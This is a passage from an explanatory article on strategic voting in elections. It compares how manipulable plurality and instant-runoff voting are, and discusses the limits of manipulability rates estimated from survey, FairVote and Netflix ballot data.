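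Political scientists have also asked how much a single voter can expect to gain from an insincere ballot. In *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, Eggers and Nowacki (2024) compare plurality and instant-runoff voting using 160 election surveys with about 220,000 respondents. For each respondent, they calculated the expected benefit of casting the best possible ballot instead of a sincere one, given uncertainty about how others would vote.

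This differs from a manipulability rate in four ways. It concerns individuals instead of coalitions, uses what the voter knows before the election instead of assuming full knowledge, and measures the size of the gain instead of whether a gain is possible. It also allows other people to vote strategically, whereas the test for coalitional manipulability assumes that everyone outside the coalition votes sincerely.

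When voters had fairly precise beliefs and few others voted strategically, the average expected gain from strategic voting was about five times higher under plurality than under instant-runoff voting. The gap widened when voters were less certain or more of the others voted strategically. But when beliefs were precise and everyone else was sincere, a larger share of voters could benefit under instant-runoff voting, although each gained less. Instant-runoff voting is therefore less susceptible in terms of average gain, but it does not always give fewer voters an incentive to vote strategically.

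*The probability of casting a pivotal vote in an instant runoff voting election* used simulations to estimate how likely a single ballot is to be decisive, and found similar chances under the two rules. This result is compatible with a different conclusion about coalitions, because it concerns only single voters.

### How far to trust the rates

All the rates from real ballots are based on the assumption that the ballots were sincere, or nearly so. Durand acknowledges that nobody can check this afterwards. If the assumption is wrong, a manipulated election can look immune. In the running example, C wins the sincere instant-runoff vote. If nine of the 40 A-voters rank B first instead, the first count is A 31, B 34 and C 35, so A is eliminated and B beats C by 65 to 35.

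An analyst who takes those ballots as sincere will find the election immune to manipulation. A would lose a final against either opponent. The 35 supporters of C cannot eliminate B, because that would take 39 first-place votes, 35 for C and four more for A. The election would therefore count in the dataset as evidence of resistance, although a coalition had just manipulated it. If successful strategic voting is common in American instant-runoff elections, the true rate could be higher than 4%.

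The FairVote ballots also come from elections that used only one rule. Under Borda's rule or plurality, voters might fill in their ballots differently, and different candidates might run. The comparison assumes that the preferences on these ballots would stay the same under every rule, which is reasonable for comparing the rules' mechanics but less so for predicting the effects of a reform.

Random completion can overstate how many voters prefer a losing candidate to the winner. Suppose 40 voters list only A, 35 list only C and 25 list only B. After completion, about half of the B-voters rank C above A, so around 47 voters prefer C to A. That is more than A's 40 votes, so plurality is manipulable. If the B-voters don't care whether A or C wins, only 35 voters prefer C to A and only 25 prefer B to A, so the election is immune. The 62 versions do not correct this, because each one gives every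 voter a preference between every two candidates.

The Netflix data largely avoid this problem, since every voter has rated every candidate. But films do not campaign, form parties or withdraw in favour of one another, and nobody has to accept the result. The method also favours widely seen films, which may be more evenly matched than the candidates in a typical election. The Netflix rates are weak evidence of how often political elections are manipulable. They are better evidence of which voting rules are manipulable more often than others, because the ranking of the rules is nearly the same in the FairVote elections.

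How often a rule with graded ballots is manipulable depends heavily on which grades are considered sincere. In the German survey data, range voting is manipulable in 82% of elections if voters' sincere ballots repeat their survey ratings, but in only 30% if those ballots stretch the ratings to use the whole scale. A voter who rates three politicians 2, 3 and 4 on a scale from −5 to 5 can gain influence by using the extremes. Comparisons between graded and ranked rules are therefore less reliable than comparisons among ranked rules.

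A rate of 37% means that a coalition could have changed the winner in 37% of the elections, but none of these studies observed a coalition doing so. A low rate also doesn't mean that voters rank the candidates sincerely. In a laboratory experiment on instant-runoff voting, Dellis and Kröger (2024) found that the system's complexity hindered strategic voting, but participants tended to respond by using a rule of thumb instead of ranking sincerely.
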